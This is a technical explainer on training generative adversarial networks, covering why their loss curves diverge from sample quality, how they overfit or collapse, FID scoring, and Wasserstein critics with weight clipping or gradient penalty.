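# Why training loss and sample quality diverge in GANs, and how adversarial generative models overfit

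## How a GAN is trained and what its loss curves record

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning model that produces new examples resembling a collection of real ones, most often photographs. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, real or generated, and estimates the probability that it is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's weights to better separate real images from generated ones and adjusting the generator's weights to make that separation worse. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method.

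Each network has a loss, the number its updates are meant to lower, and people who train GANs usually plot both. These curves can't be read like those of most machine learning models. For most models, a falling loss means the model is improving, and a gap between the loss on training data and the loss on held-out data (real examples from the same source that weren't used in training) means it is overfitting.

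### The training loop

Inkawhich (2018), in *DCGAN Tutorial*, the official GAN lesson for the programming library PyTorch, trains a small convolutional GAN on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The random input to the generator, the latent code, is a list of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. One pass of the loop goes like this:

1. Draw 128 real images and run them through the discriminator. The loss for this batch is the average of −log D(x), where D(x) is the discriminator's output for image x.
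2. Draw 128 latent codes z, run the generator on them, and run the resulting images G(z) through the discriminator. The loss for this batch is the average of −log(1 − D(G(z))).
3. Add the two losses and take one gradient step on the discriminator's weights. The generator's weights stay put.
4. Run the same 128 generated images through the discriminator again, now that its weights have changed, and compute the average of −log D(G(z)). Follow the gradient of this number back through the discriminator into the generator, and take one step on the generator's weights only.

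Inkawhich repeats this 1,583 times per epoch (one pass through the dataset) for five epochs. Real images are used only in step 1, so the generator gets information about them only from the gradient passed back through the discriminator.

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs, they allowed for several discriminator steps per generator step but used one, the option that required the least computation. They decided against training the discriminator to completion before each generator step, partly because it would take too much computation and partly because the discriminator would overfit on a finite dataset. Overfitting was therefore a concern from the start of GAN research, initially for the discriminator.

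### The value function and the non-saturating loss

The discriminator's steps raise a single quantity, the value function:

$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

𝔼 stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over latent codes in the second. Both logarithms are zero or negative, so V is at most zero, and it approaches zero when the discriminator outputs nearly 1 on real images and nearly 0 on generated ones. If the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, the best a discriminator can do is output 1/2 everywhere, which makes V equal to −log 4, about −1.386. In the original formulation, the generator is trained to lower V. Against an ideal discriminator, this is equivalent to lowering the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions.

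That version trains badly because its gradient is weak early on. Generated images look nothing like photographs at that stage, so D(G(z)) is close to zero, where log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat. If a is the discriminator's raw output before the final function converts it to a probability, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to a is −D, and the slope of −log D is −(1 − D). For a sample with D = 0.001, the first slope has size 0.001 and the second 0.999. Both push in the same direction, but −log D pushes about a thousand times harder when the generator has the most to correct.

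Goodfellow and colleagues therefore already recommended the second form in 2014, and step 4 above uses it:

$$L_G = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log D(G(z))]$$

This is the non-saturating loss. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, still presents it as the common choice. Goodfellow, in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), calls its motivation heuristic and points out that the game is no longer zero-sum, so no single value function describes it. The generator's and discriminator's loss curves therefore plot two different functions of the same pair of networks, and one is not simply the negative of the other.

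### Reading the two curves

The curve that Inkawhich labels Loss_D is the sum from step 3, which is −V estimated on one batch of real and one batch of generated images. Loss_G is the non-saturating loss from step 4. Inkawhich also logs the average D(x) and the average D(G(z)), the latter both before and after the discriminator's update. (Some authors, Goodfellow in his tutorial among them, put a factor of 1/2 in front of every term, which halves all the losses. It is worth checking before comparing two plots.)

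Here are some lines from the log, with the theoretical endpoint for comparison:

| Point in the run | Loss_D | Loss_G | D(x) | D(G(z)) before / after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1, iteration 50 | 0.0851 | 12.3804 | 0.9438 | 0.0000 / 0.0000 |
| Epoch 1, iteration 200 | 1.3758 | 6.7867 | 0.9747 | 0.5740 / 0.0029 |
| Epoch 2, iteration 400 | 1.3809 | 2.1831 | 0.3719 | 0.0092 / 0.1816 |
| Epoch 5, iteration 950 | 1.9066 | 0.4034 | 0.1997 | 0.0087 / 0.7049 |
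| Epoch 5, iteration 1,000 | 0.5548 | 2.8483 | 0.8634 | 0.2934 / 0.0779 |
| Epoch 5, iteration 1,550 | 0.5696 | 1.7800 | 0.6674 | 0.0904 / 0.2047 |
| Perfect generator, D = 1/2 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

The lowest discriminator loss in the printed log comes at iteration 50 of nearly 8,000, when the discriminator's task was easy because the generator had barely begun to learn and its images were bad. Two later rows are within about 0.01 of the theoretical endpoint of 1.386, but only because the discriminator gave most real and generated images high scores at iteration 200 and low scores in epoch 2.

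At iteration 200, a single discriminator step lowered the average score of the same 128 images from 0.57 to 0.003. If Inkawhich had computed the generator's loss just before that step instead of after it, the curve would have shown a very different point. Loss_G also rose sevenfold between iterations 950 and 1,000 of the last epoch, though fifty small steps are unlikely to have made the faces nearly that much worse.

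The losses show some trend despite the noise. Averaged over the 32 lines printed in each epoch, Loss_G falls from 5.0 in the first epoch to 2.7 in the last, and Loss_D rises from 0.66 to 0.80. Both move toward the theoretical endpoint, which requires the discriminator's loss to get worse.

### What a per-example error provides

An autoencoder makes a useful contrast. It also has two networks, but they cooperate: an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. The loss is the distance between the original and the rebuilt version, for instance the average squared difference between pixels. Models that train by maximum likelihood have a loss of the same character. An autoregressive model, to take the simplest case from Chen's textbook, predicts each part of an example from the parts before it, so the log-probability of the whole example is a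 sum:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Training minimises the negative of this sum, averaged over the training set.

The formula for such a loss stays the same throughout training, so its values at step 1,000 and step 10,000 are on the same scale, and a lower value means a better fit. One can also compute the loss for any single example, including one not used in training, and so plot one curve for the training data and another for held-out data. While both curves fall, the model is learning something that applies beyond its training data. When the training curve keeps falling but the held-out curve turns upward, the model is fitting peculiarities of its training examples, and the natural place to stop is the lowest point of the held-out curve.

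A GAN has neither a fixed measure of error nor an error for each real image. The discriminator determines the generator's loss, and it changes at every iteration. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, describe the resulting curves as largely uninformative, because an update to one network can undo the progress of the other. The generator has no error on a given real image because it maps codes to images, and nothing in training pairs a real image with a code. Usually one also cannot compute the probability that the generator gives to a real image. The discriminator does score individual images, and one can compare its scores on training and held-out images, but the comparison describes the discriminator rather than the generator.

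Likelihood curves can also mislead about sample quality. Grnarova and colleagues note from earlier work that a model can reach a high likelihood and still produce poor-looking samples. But the held-out curve is a reliable check on generalisation, in the same units as the model's training objective, and it takes almost no extra computation.

### Overfitting, memorisation and mode collapse

People use these three words loosely when they discuss GANs, sometimes for the same bad batch of samples, but much of the evidence makes sense only if each word has its own meaning.

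Overfitting is a systematic difference in how a model treats its training data and held-out data. Either network can overfit. A discriminator that gives training photographs higher scores than equally real held-out photographs has overfitted, whatever the generator produces.

Memorisation is a form of overfitting in which the generator produces near-copies of particular training examples. It counts as overfitting because the generator does not reproduce held-out examples this way. A generator could also overfit more subtly, for example by rendering the training faces slightly more accurately than other faces, without copying any of them.

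In mode collapse, the generator covers only a small part of the variety in the data. Goodfellow and colleagues described it in 2014 as "the Helvetica scenario", where too many latent codes lead to the same output, and warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator could cause it. Grnarova and colleagues give the example of a GAN trained on images of handwritten digits that ended up drawing only one of the ten digits. A generator can collapse this way without copying any training image, whereas one that reproduced every training image and nothing else would have memorised the training set completely while keeping all of its variety.

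Chen explains why GANs are much more prone to collapse than likelihood models. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to a kind of image in the data, but the adversarial losses contain no such penalty. If convincing images of one kind are enough to keep D(G(z)) high, the generator's loss stays low no matter how many other kinds are missing.

### FID, and the present use of adversarial training

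Since the losses are so hard to read, researchers mostly report a separate score, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, which comes from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. The procedure feeds the real images, and typically 50,000 generated ones, through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and keeps the activations of its last pooling layer, a list of numbers that describes the visual content of each image. It then summarises each set by the mean m and covariance matrix C of those numbers, treats both sets as Gaussian, and computes the distance between the two Gaussians (the subscript w marks the real images):

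$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score is better, and zero means that the means and covariances agree exactly. Heusel and colleagues checked that the score rises steadily as one adds noise or blur to real faces, or replaces some of the faces with unrelated pictures. Their small GANs reached 21.4 on celebrity faces with ordinary training and 12.5 with separately tuned learning rates for the two networks. Scores from different datasets are not comparable. Heusel and colleagues computed the statistics for real images from the training set, so a generator that overfit by reproducing the training set would get a perfect score.

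Diffusion models, which build an image through many small denoising steps, have taken over much of image generation, but GANs are still being developed because their generators are faster, needing only one pass. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) built both networks from transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and trained them on the compressed codes of a pretrained autoencoder instead of on pixels. Their largest model, GAT-XL/2, reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 epochs on ImageNet-256, a standard benchmark of 256-by-256-pixel photographs in a thousand categories. In their comparison, the strongest one-step flow model, a relative of diffusion, had a worse FID of 3.43 after 240 epochs.

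That is no longer the best one-step result. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29 and *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) reports 1.05. Both methods steer the generator's samples along a computed direction. Adversarial losses are still used, including the non-saturating loss from 2014, which Li, You and Huang (2026) use in *ROAD* to turn large text-to-image diffusion models into one-step generators.

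GAT uses a different loss, which depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a real and a generated image. The two networks still train against each other, so changing the formula does not by itself give the loss a fixed scale. Hyun and colleagues tracked their models' training by computing FID every 10,000 iterations.

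## Why the two losses do not measure sample quality

If the discriminator were always the best possible one for the current generator, its loss would measure how far the generated images are from the real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this when they introduced GANs. In practice, the discriminator is only partly trained and keeps changing, so its loss depends on both the generator's quality and its own. When the discriminator comes close to the ideal, its loss tends to stay at an extreme value even while the samples keep improving.

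### The loss against an ideal discriminator

Take a single image x. Let p(x) be its probability in the real data and q(x) its probability among generated images (for continuous data, read "probability density"). The value function adds up one contribution per image:

$$p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1 - D(x))$$

Suppose the discriminator can output any value for any image, independently of the others. It can then maximise each contribution separately. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which is zero at

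$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

An image that is three times as likely in the data as among the generated images gets a score of 3/4.

The next step is to put D* back into the value function. Write m for the equal mixture of the two distributions, (p + q)/2, so that p + q = 2m:

$$V(D^*,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{2m(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{2m(x)}\right]$$

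Each factor of 2 contributes −log 2, which makes −log 4 in total. What remains is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, where KL(p‖m) is the average of log(p(x)/m(x)) over images from p. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), so

$$V(D^*,G) = 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) - \log 4$$

According to Chen, the divergence ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to log 2 (about 0.693), when no image could come from both. The discriminator's loss is −V, so in the ideal case it would range from 1.386 for a perfect generator down to 0 for one whose distribution doesn't overlap with the real one.

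Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that training converges requires the discriminator to reach its optimum at every step and each generator update to change the distribution q directly. Real training changes network weights instead, and Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* points out that the convexity behind the proof then no longer holds. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also reflects missing variety as well as poor realism, so it doesn't quite measure sample quality. If the data contain two equally common kinds of image and the generator makes flawless images of only one kind, the divergence is 0.216 nats rather than 0.

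Even against D*, the non-saturating loss measures a different quantity, log 2 + KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖m). In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed that its gradient equals that of KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD(p, q). KL(q‖p) is large when the generator makes images that rarely occur in the data, and small when it only leaves out some kinds of image. They suggested this as a reason why GAN samples look good but lack variety. Because the JSD term is subtracted, part of each update pushes the generator away from the data. The tutorial gives a reason to doubt that the choice of divergence explains the lack of variety, since GANs that minimise approximations of the opposite quantity, KL(p‖q), also produce few kinds of image.

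### A real discriminator gives only a lower bound

D* maximises V, so any other discriminator gives a lower value for the same generator. Rearranging the formula above gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V(D,G) + \log 2 \;\le\; \mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$$

The size of the shortfall also has an exact form. Adding it back turns the inequality into an equation for the discriminator's loss:

$$L_D = \log 4 - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim m}\big[\mathrm{KL}(D^*(x)\,\|\,D(x))\big]$$

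The last term compares two coin flips, with probabilities D*(x) and D(x) of landing heads, and averages over real and generated images. It is zero only if the discriminator is optimal. The loss therefore depends on two unknowns, the generator's distance from the data and the discriminator's distance from its optimum, so a high discriminator loss can come from a good generator or a bad discriminator.

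Inkawhich's log shows how loose the bound can be. The discriminator loss of 0.0851 at iteration 50 implies a divergence of at least 0.65, close to the maximum. The loss of 1.9066 late in the last epoch implies a divergence of at least −0.26, which is uninformative because the divergence can't be negative. So, apart from batch noise and overfitting, a low discriminator loss is good evidence that generated and real images differ, but a high loss is poor evidence that they are alike.

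*Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that training the generator to reduce a lower bound on the true divergence does not guarantee that the divergence itself falls. It recommends keeping the discriminator close to its optimum so that the bound is tight.

Huang, Berard and colleagues (2017) view the bound more favourably in *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling*. They argue that what a limited network can detect is a better objective than the true divergence. For example, a convolutional discriminator may miss small distortions that people wouldn't mind but still detect blur. This seems a reasonable defence of adversarial training, but it doesn't make the loss curve a measure of sample quality. Their objective is the value reached by the best discriminator of a given architecture, and a discriminator that takes one step per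 generator step may be far from the best.

### Two changes, one curve

Suppose that between two points on the plot the networks change from D₀ and G₀ to D₁ and G₁. The change in the value function splits into two parts:

$$V(D_1,G_1) - V(D_0,G_0) = \underbrace{V(D_0,G_1) - V(D_0,G_0)}_{\text{generator}} + \underbrace{V(D_1,G_1) - V(D_0,G_1)}_{\text{discriminator}}$$

The generator's part of the change in V is normally negative, because its updates are designed to lower V (the non-saturating loss pushes in the same direction), and the discriminator's part is normally positive. The plot shows only their sum, so a flat stretch could mean that neither network is changing or that both are changing a lot and their effects cancel. Separating the two parts requires scoring the new generator's images with the old discriminator, which the usual training loop never does.

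The loss curves can be misleading even in a simple case where the data have two equally likely outcomes. One generator produces the first outcome 90% of the time, and a better one produces it 60% of the time.

| Generator | Discriminator | Discriminator loss | Generator loss | True JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | untrained, 1/2 everywhere | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.102 |
| 90/10 | ideal for this generator | 1.183 | 0.945 | 0.102 |
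| 60/40 | ideal for this generator | 1.376 | 0.708 | 0.005 |
| 50/50 (perfect) | ideal, 1/2 everywhere | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the third row, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.6) = 0.455 for the first outcome and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4) = 0.556 for the second, so the generator's loss is −(0.6 log 0.455 + 0.4 log 0.556) = 0.708.

The bad generator in the first row has the same losses as a perfect one, because a discriminator that outputs 1/2 for everything produces these losses whatever the generator does. If a run goes from the first row to the third, the generator's loss rises and the discriminator's loss moves away from its theoretical endpoint. Judged by either loss, the samples have got worse, even though the divergence has fallen by a factor of twenty. Both losses would rank the two generators correctly if each faced its own ideal discriminator, as in the second and third rows.

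Here, the share of the change in V attributed to each network depends on which one changes first. If the generator changes first, it contributes zero, because the untrained discriminator gives every sample the same score, and the discriminator accounts for the whole rise of 0.010. If the discriminator changes first, it raises V by 0.072 and the generator then lowers it by 0.061 (all figures are rounded).

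The example deliberately pairs a bad generator with a useless discriminator. The mismatch between loss and sample quality is usually milder in real training, but it still occurs with new losses. *EmbeddGAN* (2026) replaces the discriminator with an embedding network, which turns images into lists of numbers, and uses a statistical measure of dependence as the loss. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the generator's loss settled at 0.45–0.50 by epoch 25 and then drifted up to 0.55–0.60 by epoch 300. The paper attributes this to the embedding network repeatedly getting ahead of the generator. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the loss repeatedly came close to zero during the first 70 epochs and then settled at 0.25–0.30. Picking the model with the lowest generator loss could well have meant picking one from early in training.

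A similar mismatch between loss and quality can occur when quality is measured by performance on a task. *Unsupervised domain transfer* (2026) uses adversarial training to adapt a sleep-scoring network to degraded signals. In the one run it plots, the generator and discriminator losses moved in opposite directions, but test performance didn't fall as soon as the generator loss did.

### Cycling

In a game between two networks, each can succeed at its own updates without the pair getting any closer to an equilibrium, a point where neither could do better by changing alone. The tutorial's example has one number per player. One player controls x and lowers V = xy, and the other controls y and raises it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. With very small steps the two numbers follow

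$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x$$

If the players start at x = 1, y = 0, they follow x = cos t, y = sin t, a circle around the equilibrium, and never get any closer to it. The value along this path is ½ sin 2t, which passes through its equilibrium value of zero four times per circuit. If both players instead take simultaneous steps of finite size η, their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) with each step. For η = 0.1, the distance is about 64% larger after 100 steps.

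Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in a tiny but actual GAN. Every real data point is the number 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator's raw score for an input x is ψx. With the original loss and very small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant. While θ is away from 0, the discriminator's slope ψ keeps growing and pushes θ towards the data. When θ reaches 0, the slope is at its steepest and pushes θ past 0. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the process repeats.

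The value function in this GAN depends only on the product ψθ, so it equals −log 4, the value for a perfect generator, whenever ψ or θ is zero. In each circuit, θ is zero twice, when the output is exactly right, and ψ is zero twice, when the output is farthest from the data.

Mescheder and colleagues showed that, in this example, simultaneous updates spiral outwards at any learning rate. Alternating updates, which Inkawhich's loop uses, went round in stable cycles with no sign of convergence. The non-saturating loss does converge if the steps are very small, but extremely slowly. Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs, or penalising the discriminator for steep slopes at the data, makes training converge. Switching to a newer loss doesn't help on its own. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) shows that a loss on the difference between real and generated scores,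 the type that GAT uses, leads to the same equations here and therefore the same cycles.

How far this applies to large networks is less certain. Mescheder and colleagues note that earlier work had proved convergence, at least from a nearby starting point, for distributions that cover the whole input space. Their counterexample works because the data sit at a single point. They argue that natural images are closer to that case because they fill only a thin part of the space of all pixel combinations. The tutorial reports that GANs in practice often seem to oscillate between kinds of sample. In one of its illustrations, the data form several separate clusters, and the generator produces one cluster at a time, moving to another whenever the discriminator learns to reject the current one.

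### Saturation near log 2

Training a lagging discriminator until the lower bound is tight often does not make the loss track sample quality, because the true divergence stays at its maximum.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a simple case. The data are points on a vertical line segment in the plane, and the generator produces points on an identical segment a distance θ to the side. Unless θ is zero, the segments share no points, so the ideal discriminator makes no mistakes and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2. Moving the generator's segment from ten units away to a thousandth of a unit away leaves this divergence unchanged, while the Wasserstein distance, which equals |θ|, falls from 10 to 0.001.

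Arjovsky and Bottou argued that much the same is true of images. Inkawhich's generator makes a 64 by 64 colour image, which is 12,288 numbers, from a latent code of only 100. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the outputs of such a network lie on surfaces with no more dimensions than the code, so they fill almost none of the space of possible images. Real photographs probably occupy a thin region too, though the support for that is partly empirical. Two thin surfaces in a large space typically miss each other or cross in a negligible set, just as two curves on paper usually meet only at isolated points. Under these conditions a perfect discriminator exists and the divergence is log 2, however close the surfaces are.

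A perfect discriminator can exist without a network being able to find it, so Arjovsky and Bottou tested whether a network would. They trained a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, for 1, 10 and 25 epochs. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero all three times, even after 25 epochs, when they considered the samples remarkably good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 iterations. The discriminator could therefore have reached a loss near zero at every stage of training. In the ordinary run, the loss stayed higher largely because the discriminator had too little time to catch up with a changing generator.

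With the original generator loss, a near-perfect discriminator also stops the generator from learning. The discriminator's output is almost flat around the generated images, so the generator gets almost no gradient. In the same experiment, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator iterations. Someone using that loss has to choose between a discriminator good enough for the loss to approximate the divergence and one that gives the generator a usable gradient.

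How early the loss saturates depends on the discriminator's architecture. Huang and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon estimate between handwritten digits and rotated copies of them. The estimate saturated quickly as the rotation angle grew, except with very simple discriminators such as a linear one. But the linear discriminator couldn't distinguish clean digits from digits with added pixel noise.

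### The curves for the bedroom GANs

Arjovsky and colleagues plotted this estimate over the course of real training runs. They used LSUN Bedrooms, a collection of bedroom photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels, and the quantity on their plots is ½V + log 2, the lower bound derived above. (Their printed definition of the divergence lacks the factor of ½, but the plots use the version with a maximum of log 2.) They tried three pairings of networks:

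- With a DCGAN generator and a DCGAN discriminator, the samples improved while the estimate rose or stayed flat.
- With a plain fully connected generator and a DCGAN discriminator, the estimate rose.
- With fully connected networks for both, the estimate went up and down regardless of sample quality.

The estimate often stayed very close to log 2. At that level, some runs produced recognisable bedrooms and others had collapsed to a single nonsensical image. Arjovsky and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they plotted the generator's loss instead of the discriminator's.

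The formula for the lower bound suggests why an estimate can rise while samples improve. If the true divergence stays at or near log 2, its maximum, it can barely rise, so any increase in the estimate comes mostly from the discriminator getting closer to its optimum.

These plots are fairly weak evidence. They show one smoothed curve per pairing, and Arjovsky and colleagues judged the samples by eye and computed no correlation. The plots are enough to establish that loss and sample quality can diverge in an ordinary GAN, but they give little indication of how often this happens. In Inkawhich's run, by contrast, the estimate fell during training, from 0.36 to 0.29 when converted from the average discriminator losses for the first and last epochs. A GAN user can't tell which kind of run it is just from seeing the curve rise or fall.

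### Whether a GAN has to lower a divergence

*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation for how the bedroom samples could improve while the Jensen–Shannon divergence was stuck at log 2. The divergence describes where training should end, with the generator matching the data, but training doesn't have to get there by lowering the divergence at each step. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues argue that most routes to the equilibrium don't lower it at each step.

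Fedus and colleagues also object that the saturation argument applies to what they call the minimax loss, in which the generator lowers V itself, while practical GANs mostly use the non-saturating loss. When D is close to zero, the non-saturating loss is roughly minus the discriminator's raw score. The generator therefore follows the slope of the score, which can be steep even where D is almost flat. Fedus and colleagues show this for two widely separated bell curves, where the gradient stays strong even if the discriminator is ideal.

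Bell curves are a favourable case because they always overlap slightly, so the ideal raw score is finite everywhere. The ideal score is infinite for the two parallel segments, so only a discriminator that falls short of the ideal can provide a useful slope. Fedus and colleagues tested a version of this problem in which the data lay on a line in a higher-dimensional space and the generator could also produce only a line. They trained for 200,000 generator steps, with five discriminator updates per step. The non-saturating GAN moved its line onto the data, although the divergence gives no useful gradient for this task. They note that this single success refutes the claim that the task is impossible.

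However, the fit could get worse as the number of dimensions grew, and it was worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator step than with 1, 5 or 10. Of the variants compared, the plain non-saturating GAN was also the most sensitive to its settings.

Arjovsky and Bottou also examined the non-saturating loss. They proved that if the discriminator differs from a perfect one by purely random errors, the generator's updates have infinite variance. They conceded that this assumption is too strong, so they also measured the gradients on their frozen DCGANs. As the new discriminator trained, the gradients grew larger and noisier, and updates that used them clearly lowered sample quality. The poor results with 100 discriminator updates are consistent with these measurements. The two groups' experiments are compatible if a moderately trained discriminator gives the generator a useful direction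 and a nearly perfect one doesn't. The tutorial presents strong discriminators as less of a problem and recommends changing the loss instead of weakening the discriminator, but it also reports that extra discriminator steps usually bring no clear improvement.

The objection has limited bearing on how to read the loss curves. The discriminator's loss has the same formula whichever loss the generator uses, so it can saturate either way. Arjovsky and colleagues' DCGAN baseline already used the non-saturating loss, so its improving samples are an example of what Fedus and colleagues describe. The generator's non-saturating loss has the opposite problem because it has no upper limit. If the discriminator's raw score for a generated image falls from −5 to −10, the generator's loss on that image doubles from about 5 to about 10, even if the image has not changed.

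## Wasserstein critics: a loss that often follows quality

If the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 however close the generated images get to the real ones, training the discriminator better can't make an ordinary GAN's loss informative. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), which replaces the divergence with a distance that shrinks as the generated images approach the real ones. Its loss curve is often easier to interpret, although the loss turned out to be a poor estimate of that distance.

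### The distance and its dual form

Picture each distribution as a pile of earth. A transport plan specifies how much earth to move from each point of one pile to each point of the other, so that the first pile takes the shape of the second. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the earth travels under the cheapest plan γ:

$$W(p,q) = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

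For images, ‖x − y‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Finding the cheapest plan for whole distributions of images is intractable, so WGANs use an equivalent formula, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual:

$$W(p,q) = \max_{\lVert f\rVert_L \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)]$$

Here f gives every image a score. The condition under the maximum requires f to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of two images can't differ by more than the distance between the images. Under any transport plan, each pair of a real image x and a generated image y contributes f(x) − f(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖, so the difference in average scores never exceeds the plan's cost. By the duality theorem, the difference for the best f equals the lowest cost of any plan.

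In a WGAN, a neural network called the critic takes the place of f. It is a discriminator that doesn't convert its scores to probabilities, so the scores are unbounded. The critic's updates widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, and the generator's updates raise the scores of generated images. The critic's loss is the negative of this gap, so it is usually negative and rises towards zero as the samples improve. Many plots show the gap itself, so lower is better.

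### Two point masses

Suppose every real example is 0 and the generator always outputs t. As with the two parallel segments, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for any positive t, while the Wasserstein distance is t.

The best critic here is f(x) = −x. It gives the real data a score of 0 and the generated data a score of −t, a gap of t. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the generator's gradient is just as strong when the generated data is far from the real data as when it is close.

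Without the Lipschitz condition, the gap would have no maximum, because f(x) = −1000x would give a gap of 1000t and a steeper function would give a larger one. If the scores may change by up to K per unit of distance between points, the largest gap is K times the Wasserstein distance. The gap still rises and falls with the Wasserstein distance, but we need to know K to calculate one from the other.

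### Weight clipping and the gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic's slope by clipping its weights. After each update, they moved any weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearest endpoint. Bounded weights keep the slope at or below some limit K, but K depends on the architecture and is generally unknown. For a critic with a single weight, f(x) = wx, K is 0.01. Adding a second layer of the same kind lowers K to 0.0001.

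They called clipping a "clearly terrible" method. If the clipping range is wide, the weights can take a long time to reach its limits, making it harder to train the critic fully. If the range is narrow, gradients can vanish in a deep network. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) that clipped critics learned overly simple functions. In a 12-layer network, the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping ranges they tried.

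Their alternative, WGAN-GP, adds a gradient penalty to the critic's loss:

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[(\lVert\nabla f(\hat{x})\rVert - 1)^2\right]$$

Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated image, and λ is 10. Gulrajani and colleagues proved that the best critic has slope 1 along the lines between images paired by the optimal transport plan, so the penalty pulls the slope towards 1. The penalty only approximates this condition because training pairs the images at random. Only the first two terms estimate the distance, so a plot of the distance should leave out the penalty.

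The penalty also allows slopes steeper than 1. In the point-mass example, a critic with slope −s has a score gap of st and a penalty of 10(s − 1)². The gap minus the penalty is largest at s = 1 + t/20, where the gap is t + t²/20.

| t | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance | Score gap, one clipped weight | Score gap, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.693 | 10 | 0.1 | 15 |
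| 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1005 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both score gaps fall as the generator approaches the data, but neither equals the Wasserstein distance, and the gap under the gradient penalty isn't a fixed multiple of it. Milne (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, showed that WGAN-GP in general solves a different transport problem, one that also penalizes congestion along the way.

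### Why the critic trains first

An imperfect critic has a smaller score gap than the best critic allowed under the same limit, so the curve depends on the critic as well as the generator, as in an ordinary GAN. Arjovsky and colleagues narrowed this difference by training the critic for five steps before every generator step, each on a fresh batch of 64 real and 64 generated images. If the critic stays close to its optimum, changes in the curve come mostly from the generator.

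Training the discriminator longer doesn't help in an ordinary GAN because the discriminator saturates. A Wasserstein critic's limited slope prevents this, so training the critic longer should improve both its estimate of the Wasserstein distance and the gradient it provides to the generator.

The generator's loss in a WGAN is the negative of the critic's average score for generated images, and it is much harder to interpret than the score gap. Adding 100 to every score would leave the gap unchanged but lower the generator's loss by 100. Nothing in training fixes the overall level of the scores, so the generator's loss can drift for reasons unrelated to the samples.

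### The original curves

Arjovsky and colleagues tested WGANs on the same 64 by 64 bedroom photographs, with the same three pairings of networks, as in their plots for ordinary GANs:

- With a fully connected generator and a DCGAN critic, the estimated distance fell steadily and the samples improved.
- With a DCGAN generator and a DCGAN critic, it fell quickly and the samples improved.
- With fully connected networks for both, and learning rates so high that training failed, the estimate stayed flat and so did the quality of the samples.

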